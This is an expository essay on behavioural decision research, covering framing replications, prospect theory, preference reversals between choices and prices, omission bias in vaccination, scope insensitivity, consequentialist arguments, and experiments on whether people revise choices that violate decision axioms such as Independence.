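Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, a project known as Many Labs. They dropped the word "Asian" from the framing problem and named the country in which each team was working. The framing effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently, but it was smaller than in 1981. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, cites a 99% confidence interval of 53% to 67% of the original size.

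Gaines ran his own version during the COVID-19 pandemic, when such choices had become familiar. In September and October 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine being in charge of their state's pandemic policy and to choose between two ways of loosening restrictions. The share choosing the sure option differed by about five percentage points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant. But most of the 11 other estimates he collected from 2020 were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, though all were smaller than the original effect.

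His wording bears on the dispute about meaning, although he didn't design the study to settle it. The sure option in his version would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see what happens to the rest. A third group read a description that gave both the 200 saved and the 400 deaths. If people read a number given alone as "at least" that number, the fuller description should make the sure option look worse than "200 saved" and better than "400 deaths". The sure option was more popular under the fuller description than under the deaths wording, but it was also slightly more popular than under the lives-saved wording, which the "at least" reading doesn't predict.

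All these studies use much the same story about 600 lives. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a comment on Many Labs, Monin and Oppenheimer advise researchers to test an effect with several scenarios to get a more realistic idea of its size. The exact size of the disease effect is therefore a poor guide to how much wording matters in other decisions.

### Prospect theory

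Tversky and Kahneman explain such patterns with prospect theory, a descriptive theory they had introduced in 1979. It makes two changes to expected utility. People value gains and losses from a reference point instead of final outcomes, and they multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities. For a gamble that gives x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise no change, the overall value is

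V = w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y).

A slightly different formula applies when all the outcomes are gains or all are losses.

The value function v is zero at the reference point. It flattens out as gains or losses grow, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. It is steeper for losses than for gains, since losing a sum usually hurts more than winning it pleases. The weighting function w gives impossible events a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1. In between, it overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones.

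In the disease problem, the lives-saved wording suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, so survivors are gains. The deaths wording suggests one at which nobody dies, so deaths are losses. Let v(x) be the square root of x for gains and minus twice the square root of the size of the loss for losses, and let w(1/3) = 0.3 and w(2/3) = 0.6. These functions are invented for illustration, but they have the required shape.

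| Wording | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | 0.3 × √600 = 7.3 |
| Deaths | −2 × √400 = −40 | 0.6 × (−2 × √600) = −29.4 |

The sure option scores higher under the first wording, and the gamble scores higher under the second. This reversal comes mainly from the flattening of the curve. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. The extra weight on losses doesn't contribute to the reversal, because it doubles both numbers in the bottom row. If we use the true probabilities as weights, the gambles score 8.2 and −32.7, and the choices stay the same.

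The weighting function matters more in another set of problems. Tversky and Kahneman gave each problem to a different group and let one participant in ten play for real money.

| Choice | Chose the $30 option |
|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| A game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who get through receive $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and must choose between these before the game starts | 74% |

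The second choice adds the same 75% chance of winning nothing to both options in the first, so Independence requires the same preference in both choices. Prospect theory explains the shift by a steep drop, just below certainty, in the weight people give an outcome. An option loses a larger share of its appeal when its chance falls from 100% to 80% than when it falls from 25% to 20%, though both changes cut the chance by a fifth.

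The third choice is the second one split into two stages, since a 25% chance of reaching an 80% chance is a 20% chance. But people answered it like the first, apparently because they ignored the first stage, which is the same for both options. Hammond's argument for Independence assumed that an agent would choose the same way in one stage or several, but these groups chose differently.

### How well the theory fits

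Prospect theory has support beyond the disease problem. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 money problems from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The 1979 subjects had shown a significant preference in 16 of these problems, and the pooled data from all countries showed the same preference in 15 of them. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. Twelve of 13 comparisons between pairs of problems also gave the original result, and the framing effect for money appeared in all 19 countries. The weakest result was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between the corresponding losses.

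Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these comparisons, but that figure overstates its success, because Ruggeri and colleagues count every choice that fits expected utility theory as also fitting prospect theory. The 47% of choices that fitted prospect theory alone are better evidence for it. But a pattern across a group need not hold for each person. When Ruggeri and colleagues counted how many comparisons each person answered in a way that only prospect theory allows, the most common number was five. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves called the theory approximate and incomplete, and said that it describes some individuals badly.

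### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also be inconsistent when the description of the options stays the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal average returns. One typical pair was:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average;
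- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

Subjects first chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. In the first experiment they chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked a higher price for the long shot. They rarely chose the long shot and then asked a higher price for the safer bet.

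| Experiment | Subjects analysed | Prices and payoffs | Chose the safer bet: share then pricing the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: share then pricing the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment was small but very careful. Each subject met every pair and every bet three times, heard their own earlier answers, and could revise them before the last round. Only the last round counted. A roulette wheel then produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the subject's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise the subject played it. Under this rule, subjects do best to name exactly what the bet is worth to them, because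 a higher price could make them miss an offer they would rather have taken and a lower one could make them sell for too little.

Careless answers can't explain the results either. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled each person as having one true preference but sometimes reporting it wrongly. If p is the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, the results of the three experiments would require p × (1 − p) to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but that product can't exceed 0.25.

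Selling prices show the threat to the idea of a fixed preference most clearly. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.90 and the long shot at $6. These prices mean that they like the long shot as much as $6 and the safer bet as much as $3.90. Since they prefer $6 to $3.90, they should prefer the long shot, but they chose the safer bet. No single ranking of bets and sums of money fits all these answers. A trader could sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.90, leaving them with no bet and $2.10 less. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained such a scheme to some of their subjects, and most of those they interviewed agreed to change an answer.

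With buying prices, expected utility theory allows some reversals, because paying for a bet reduces what the buyer can win from it. But reversals of the predicted kind were more common with selling prices, where the theory allows none. Prospect theory does not explain these reversals either if the reference point stays the same, since its value and weighting functions would also give each bet a single value.

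Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people attend to different things when they choose between bets and when they price them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the safer bet, which pays out almost every time, but it inflates the price of the long shot. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots were on average $3.56 above the bets' average return, while those for safer bets were 7 cents below it.

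The second experiment, which used 49 different pairs of bets, supports this explanation. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, people were more likely to price the long shot higher, but this had no effect on which bet they chose. A larger possible loss made them less likely to choose the long shot but did not affect prices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among visitors to a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. People often seem to work out a preference from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recall one they already have.

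### Which answer is wrong?

Someone whose answer to the disease problem changes with the wording could become consistent by always taking the sure option or by always gambling. Gaines calls aversion to risk a taste, not an error, so the experiment gives no reason to correct one answer instead of the other. With the bets, however, one subject who was asked to justify his price for a long shot admitted that he hadn't been thinking of the odds. His admission, rather than the conflict between his price and his choice, suggests that the price was the mistake.

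Sometimes an experiment can show that a combination of answers costs money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose A and D, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose B and C, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, an outcome $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

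So A and D are a bad pair, whatever one's attitude to risk, but neither is a bad choice alone. A cautious person could keep A and switch from D to C, for a certain loss of $510. A bolder person could keep D and switch from A to B, for a chance of gaining $1,000 overall. No other combination is certain to beat either of these pairs, so people who accept that they have given up $10 still have to decide which answer to change.

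## Experiments on choosing by consequences

Most of the subjects Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed agreed to change an answer once they saw that their answers conflicted. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies choices that people keep defending. His subjects see the options side by side, and some choose the one whose results they consider worse.

### Rules applied beyond their purpose

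Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues that people follow simple moral rules, such as "do no harm", even when these defeat their own goals. He defines consequentialism as the view that people should choose the act that they judge, overall, can be expected to do most for people's goals. Hammond's structural version left open what counts as a consequence, but Baron excludes goals that come from the moral rules in dispute.

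Baron and a colleague described six reforms to their subjects, including a 100% tax on gasoline to reduce global warming. In one study, 39% said they would vote for the tax. Among those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. Of this last group, 85% objected that the tax was unfair, 75% that it would harm some people, and 35% that it took away a choice people should have.

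In another experiment, subjects imagined ruling an island with equal numbers of bean growers and wheat growers. Most rejected any trade deal that lowered one group's income to raise the other's, even when the loss was a small fraction of the gain and fell on the richer group. People also set penalties without regard to their effects. Baron and Ilana Ritov told subjects in one case that a heavier penalty would push drug companies to make safer products, and in another that it would drive a product off the market and leave only less safe ones. Most subjects, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both cases.

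Baron attributes this to people overgeneralising rules. Pupils who learn to find the area of a parallelogram by multiplying base by height often use the same formula on figures it doesn't fit, because they have learned the rule without its justification. Similarly, when a child hits a younger brother, a parent says "don't hurt people", and the child keeps the rule. It usually gives good results, partly because harmful acts are more often intentional than harmful omissions. But people still apply it when the act and the omission are equally intentional, and they are far more attached to it than pupils are to a formula. Baron admits there is no direct evidence yet that moral rules develop like this.

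The voters may not have contradicted themselves either. They may have considered only money and emissions when judging "good" and "harm", and thought of fairness as a separate matter. If so, they never made the overall judgement that Baron's definition requires. This explanation is less plausible when only deaths are at stake.

### The vaccination experiment

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to consider a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but the side effects kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students saw a table listing the net reduction in deaths and the cost per life saved for vaccine death rates from 0 to 9 per 10,000. They gave the highest rate they thought the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination program. Someone who wants as few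 children as possible to die should answer 9.

| Highest tolerable deaths from the vaccine, per 10,000 | Share of students |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 1 to 8 | 57% |
| 9 or 10 | 9% |
| No usable answer | 11% |

A student who answers 5 would reject a vaccine that kills 6 children in every 10,000, even though four more would die without it. Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by not acting over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Researchers have since found it in language models too. Ritov and Baron write in their introduction that most of their subjects showed no bias, but that is hard to reconcile with the numbers in the table.

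The students weren't trying to save money, since a fivefold increase in the price of the vaccine made almost no difference. Some objected to compulsion, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment, with 28 students, the average limit was about 5.5 when they decided for their own child and 5.8 when they decided whether to support a law.

The way the vaccine led to deaths did make a difference. When the first group learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the maximum rate. In the second experiment, the average limit for one's own child rose to 7.1 when vaccinated children died because the vaccine had failed to stop the flu, although the same number of deaths is just as bad for the children whatever the cause. The limit fell to 4.4 when the students read that only some children were susceptible to the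 side effects and that no test was available to identify them. The students could not use this information, because the overall risk was the same.

Several students explained that they would feel more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for one from the flu. Baron answers with what he calls a Golden Rule argument. If a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from the disease and a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying from the vaccine, she should want whoever decides for her to vaccinate her. When Baron presented this argument to subjects in a 1992 study, the bias largely disappeared. Many of them seem to have had no settled belief that harm from acting is worse than harm from not acting.

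Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, dispute that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Someone with omission bias would refuse the vaccine, but a clear majority in both groups chose it. In two further experiments, Connolly and Reb found problems with the earlier measures that could make most people seem opposed to vaccination when they were not. For example, asking people for the highest risk they would tolerate is different from asking them to choose, and someone unsure what to say may pick a number near the middle of the scale.

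They found that people's intentions depended more on how much regret they expected to feel if things went badly. Expected regret led some people to vaccinate and others to refuse. Ritov and Baron had already considered regret as a defence of refusing and called it a kind of selfishness, because the parent feels the regret but the child runs the risk. They also thought people might regret harmful acts less if they changed their minds about omissions. Their answer works as a criticism of choosing by regret, but it doesn't restore the claim that most people prefer inaction.

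Baron and Ritov later reviewed this and other challenges in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, including Prentice and Koehler's suggestion that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for whatever is normal. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2021) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. On average, judgements and decisions about acts and omissions differed by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. People seem to blame others more for harmful acts than for harmful omissions, but the evidence that this makes them choose worse is weaker.

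Some evidence comes from real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and Baron reports that people with omission bias were more likely to resist vaccination. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a later study of parents, reports that those with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. But these are correlations, and parents who already distrust a vaccine may give answers that look like omission bias because they don't believe the risks stated in the question.

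### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The students in the vaccination experiments paid attention to the number of deaths, but people in some surveys seem to ignore numbers altogether. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to estimate the damage by contingent valuation, a method that asks people how much they would pay to protect something with no market price. The company hired researchers to study whether such answers are valid.

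For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory waterfowl. The number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, depending on the version of the questionnaire, which is roughly the range of bird deaths in actual oil spills. The amount people said they would pay barely changed. A person who would offer $50 in every version values each bird at 2.5 cents when there are 2,000 and at 0.025 cents when there are 200,000.

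The team designed the study with a court case in mind, and Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of its members, later wrote that the company put no pressure on them. A 1992 study by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had similar results. People offered to pay about as much for better equipment and trained personnel for rescue operations as for broader programs that included both.

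People don't have to value the birds in exact proportion to their number, since they have limited budgets and may care less about each additional bird. But it is odd if 198,000 more birds are worth almost nothing. Defenders of contingent valuation attributed the anomalies to poor survey technique, or to the effects of income and the availability of substitutes. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson reviews tests of this kind and argues that such surveys are not typically insensitive to scale.

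Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, think the respondent pictures a typical case, such as a single bird in trouble, and reports how strongly they feel about it on a scale that happens to be in dollars. On this view, the question doesn't measure a valuation, and the size of the set has almost no effect on what the respondent pictures.

In one study, 1,441 museum visitors considered some of 37 public problems, such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon. Each visitor gave only one kind of answer: what they would pay, how far they supported a proposed solution, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. The ranking by payment was similar to the other rankings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. This fits the theory, but one would expect people to pay more for what they consider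 more important even if the theory were wrong. The insensitivity to numbers is better evidence, since a feeling about a typical bird can be equally strong however many birds there are.

If Kahneman and colleagues are right, the survey shows that people hadn't yet worked out what 2,000 or 200,000 birds were worth to them, not that they consider the larger number no more valuable. Their answers would then be a poor basis for assessing damages. The problem also affects real choices if people give to charity or vote based on the same feeling. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that people often do, but all their evidence comes from hypothetical questions.

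### Counting and multiplying

The proposed remedy is to stop relying on the feeling, count the outcomes, and multiply them by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, defends it in his 2008 essay "Circular Altruism" with the slogan "shut up and multiply".

Suppose a coastguard has one boat and can attempt only one of two rescues. Eight people are on a rock, and she is certain to reach them before the tide does. Another fifty are on a sinking ferry, and she has a 0.3 probability of reaching it in time.

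| Where the boat goes | Probability of success | People saved if it succeeds | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rock | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The ferry | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |

Her intuition may favour the rock, because success there is certain and fifty deaths probably don't feel six times as bad as eight. If she multiplies the number of people by the probability of saving them, she will go to the ferry, although she will probably arrive too late, in which case all 58 people will die. The ferry is the better choice as long as the probability of reaching it in time is above 8/50, or 0.16, so if she thinks it is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, she doesn't need a more exact estimate.

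As in the disease problem, expected utility theory alone allows either choice. The instruction to multiply adds the ethical claim that each life saved counts as much as any other. The usual reason for accepting this claim is that the fiftieth passenger has as much to lose as the first.

A version of the Golden Rule argument supports the same policy. Someone who knew they would be one of the 58, but not where, would have a 14% chance of survival if the boat went to the rock and a 26% chance if it went to the ferry. But the people on the rock already know where they are, so they have good reason to want the boat sent to them. The vaccination case has no such group, because the vaccine lowers the risk for every child, as far as anyone can tell beforehand.

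Multiplying also doesn't help if we count the wrong thing. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Scope insensitivity* objected that a few dozen saved birds may breed until they fill their habitat, so saving a hundred times as many may not leave a hundred times as many in the end. If so, the number of birds saved is a poor measure of the outcome, and we should instead multiply the result of a better model of the bird population.

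### Doing harm and allowing it

Now suppose the only way to the ferry is through a narrow channel, where the boat's wake will drown two people in a canoe. If the coastguard goes to the rock, ten people will live, including the two in the canoe. If she goes to the ferry, the expected number of survivors is still 15. The ferry is therefore the better choice by expected survivors, but many people would say she must not drown the canoeists to get there.

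They may be right. The canoeists are in no danger until the coastguard puts them in it. Any right they have not to be killed would protect them little if it lapsed whenever others would gain more from their deaths. John Rawls objected that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, treat a society like a single person. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but the canoeists would get nothing in return for their loss.

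Treating harm done and harm allowed alike also makes morality very demanding. If letting a stranger die is as bad as killing one, someone who pays for a holiday with money that could have saved a life has done something terrible. Baron comes close to accepting this when he suggests that we may be as obligated to help the world's poor as we are not to hurt them. A critic would take that as a reason to reject the theory.

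Baron replies that philosophers who defend the distinction appeal to their intuitions about cases, and that those intuitions are what is in dispute. If they come from overgeneralised rules, they are poor evidence. But his own argument isn't neutral either. He asks which norms we have reason to endorse and allows only the achievement of goals as a reason, so his test favours consequentialism. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die will not accept that test.

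The moral objection is much weaker against vaccination than against drowning the canoeists. When parents decide for their own child, the same child faces both risks, so they aren't sacrificing one person for another. Yet Ritov and Baron's students set about the same limit for their own child as for a law covering everyone. Concern for the people who would lose out can't explain the students' reluctance to vaccinate their own child. They said they were worried about responsibility, but a parent who wants above all for the child to live has little reason to put that first.

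### A standard for acts and a procedure for choosing

Another objection is that someone who asks whether a good rule has an exception in their own case is likely to find one. Baron, following the philosopher R. M. Hare, gives the example of a person deciding whether an extramarital affair is for the best, even though they believe that most are not. Following simple rules makes such exceptions harder to justify, and it also takes less time than weighing the consequences.

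Consequentialists can accept all of this by separating the standard for judging acts from the procedure people use to choose them, much as Thoma did for expected utility. People may choose by following a rule, asking a friend or calculating. On this view, the best acts are those with the best consequences, and the best procedure is the one that leads to the best consequences when fallible people use it. Baron makes a similar distinction between normative and prescriptive models.

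For example, suppose that breaking a rule saves two lives if the agent has judged the situation correctly and loses one life if not. If r is the share of cases the agent judges correctly, breaking the rule saves 2r − (1 − r) lives on average, which is positive only if r is greater than 1/3. An agent who broke the rule in 100 cases and was right in 30 would save 60 lives and lose 70, so they should keep the rule, even though breaking it would have been better in those 30 cases. If careful checking raised their accuracy to 50%, they should check and break the rule when the check favours doing so.

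This is a good response to the worry about self-serving calculation, but it doesn't answer the moral objection. Someone who objects to drowning the canoeists thinks it would be wrong even if all the coastguard's numbers were correct. A consequentialist can explain why coastguards should have a strong aversion to killing bystanders and why we should be glad that they do. But if the numbers are as stated, the consequentialist still has to say that going to the ferry would be the better act.

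The distinction also doesn't justify every rule people follow. Baron accepts that learning a better rule may take too much effort, but he denies that this should make us confident in the one we have. He thinks careful analysis is most worthwhile for large public decisions, because the stakes justify the effort and people who debate in groups can catch each other's errors. Vaccination policy is a good candidate because officials can compare death rates with and without the vaccine, outsiders can check their figures, and the officials usually have more time to decide than a coastguard responding to a sinking ferry.

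## Experiments that ask people whether their choices were mistakes

Baron judges his subjects by a standard that some of them reject. Other experimenters let people judge their own choices, by showing them a principle that one of their choices violates and asking whether they want to change anything. Savage went through much the same process in the 1950s, after an economist got him to violate one of his own axioms.

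### The Allais paradox and Savage's reversal

At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between some hypothetical gambles. In the version Savage printed in his 1954 book, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes up:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
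| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Gamble 1 is certain to make them rich, and they don't want to risk that for a chance of more. With Gambles 3 and 4 they will probably win nothing either way, so they would rather have a 10% chance of $2,500,000 than an 11% chance of $500,000.

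No utility function allows both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides gives 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10 × u($2,500,000) > 0.11 × u($500,000). The two inequalities can't both be true, however little the person cares about money beyond the first $500,000.

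They violate the Independence axiom. Let A be $500,000 for certain, and let B be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of A and an 89% chance of $500,000. Gamble 2 is the same, but with B in place of A. Gambles 3 and 4 match Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89% chance is of getting nothing. Under Independence, anyone who prefers A to B must choose Gambles 1 and 3, and anyone who prefers B to A must choose Gambles 2 and 4.

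Allais thought it was reasonable to choose Gambles 1 and 4. One defence is that drawing ticket 1 is much worse news for someone who chose Gamble 2, giving up a certain fortune, than for someone who chose Gamble 4 and never expected to win. If that difference belongs in the description of the outcomes, the two zeros in the first column are different outcomes and the choices are consistent.

Savage, however, changed his mind. He noticed that the last column is the same for both gambles in each pair, so his choice wouldn't matter if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up. That left the first 11 tickets, for which Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten in eleven chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his first answers, but he wrote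 that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

Savage could tell from the sure-thing principle that his answers conflicted, but he had to consult his own taste to find out which one to change. If he had preferred the ten in eleven chance, he would have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

Franz Dietrich, Antonios Staras and Robert Sugden analysed this reasoning in 2021. They argue that Savage could reason his way to a new preference like this, but that his example doesn't support the view that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. Savage already accepted the principle he reasoned from, and someone who rejects it can follow every step and have no reason to switch.

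### Showing people the arguments

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a more general version of Savage's test. If people revise a choice once they understand which axiom it violates, the choice was irrational by their own standards. If they keep it, they may be right to reject the axiom.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like Allais's, showed each of them an argument against their answers, and let them choose again. People who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument like Savage's, and people who had followed it read one like Allais's. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. But the sample was small, and because the choices were hypothetical, nobody lost anything by sticking to a careless answer.

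Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people in Germany, who could win real money from their choices:

| First choices | People | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | 87 | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| Violated it | 60 | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

After reading the arguments, 65 of the 147 people switched sides, but the number violating the principle hardly changed, from 60 to 61. More than half of those who read Savage's argument stopped violating the principle, while a similar number of people who had followed it abandoned it.

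Some people would probably have switched just because they were choosing a second time, but this can't explain all the switching. People can violate the principle by choosing the safer gamble first and the riskier one second, which is the pattern Allais defended, or by doing the reverse. Before people read the arguments, violations were split about equally between the two patterns. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern, and 31 of the 33 people who abandoned the principle had switched to it.

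Many of these people seem to have had no settled view of the principle, and some adopted whichever position they had just read a case for. Each person saw only one of the two arguments, so nobody had to weigh them against each other. Humphrey and Kruse published a second study in 2025. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) report that violations again persisted after people had read the case against them.

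### Letting people choose the axioms first

When an experimenter explains why someone's answer is wrong, the person may give in out of embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by asking people, before they made any choices, which axioms they wanted to follow. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and the choice. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University.

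In the first stage, subjects considered 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. If they accepted transitivity, for example, and later chose A over B and B over C, the computer could choose A over C for them and pay them accordingly. Since they didn't know which lotteries a rule would apply to, they had reason to refuse any rule they wanted to make exceptions to.

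Six of the rules were axioms, six were the same axioms with the conclusion reversed, and six were meaningless rules meant to hide the connection between the others. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must choose C over A. If subjects wanted the axioms only because they were confused, tired of deciding, or eager to please the experimenter, they should have wanted the reversed rules about as often.

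In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices among lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck took these choices from earlier studies in which people had often violated the axioms. In the third stage, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The last three columns of the table give the share of these conflicts that subjects resolved by changing only their choices, resolved by giving up only the rule, or left alone. In the few remaining cases, they changed something but did not restore consistency in either of those two ways.

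| Axiom | What it requires | Subjects who wanted it | Changed the lottery choice | Gave up the axiom | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do so | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
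| Dominance | Pick the lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both does not change your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change your choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
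| Reversed rules | | about 10% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. Subjects violated the axioms they had asked for 30% of the time and those they hadn't asked for 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that many violations are not deliberate, since these subjects had just asked a computer to prevent them.

When subjects resolved a conflict between an axiom and a lottery choice by changing only one of them, they kept the axiom and changed the choice 79% of the time. When the rules were reversed versions of the axioms, subjects kept the rule only 36% of the time, so they weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

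But subjects changed nothing in more than a third of the conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some of them were tired. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. If subjects left a conflict alone because they were tired, that doesn't show whether they thought the rule or their choice was right.

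The result for Independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais paradox, is much weaker than the average. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit Independence in 31% of the cases where they conflicted with it, and did the same for a reversed version of the axiom, also in 31% of cases. Because the rates were equal, these revisions can't show that people recognise Independence as a good principle.

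The participants also answered questions that measure whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit Independence in 36% of cases and gave up the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and gave up the axiom in 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this correlation is hard to interpret. But if correcting a violation took the kind of insight Savage described, we would expect the more reflective participants to do it more often.

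### Which violations do people correct?

Bayle and his colleagues reanalysed the data from the Ohio experiment. The original analysis treated every violation as a separate observation, so subjects with more violations had more weight. They corrected for this and looked at each axiom separately. Subjects still preferred all six axioms to the reversed versions. But transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which subjects revised their choices significantly more often to fit the axiom than to fit its reverse.

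This is not evidence that people endorse their violations of the other four axioms. Subjects corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, the highest rate for any axiom, but only 5% of them had accepted reversed consistency, so there was almost nothing to compare that rate with. The numbers for branch independence are also small, with 22 violations of the axiom and 8 of its reverse. Only Independence was tested in a larger experiment, the online one, which found no difference.

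Bayle and colleagues then ran their own online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller:

| Irrelevant alternatives | Ohio laboratory: axiom | Ohio laboratory: reversed rule | New online test: axiom | New online test: reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects who wanted the rule | 83% | 12% | 78% | 51% |
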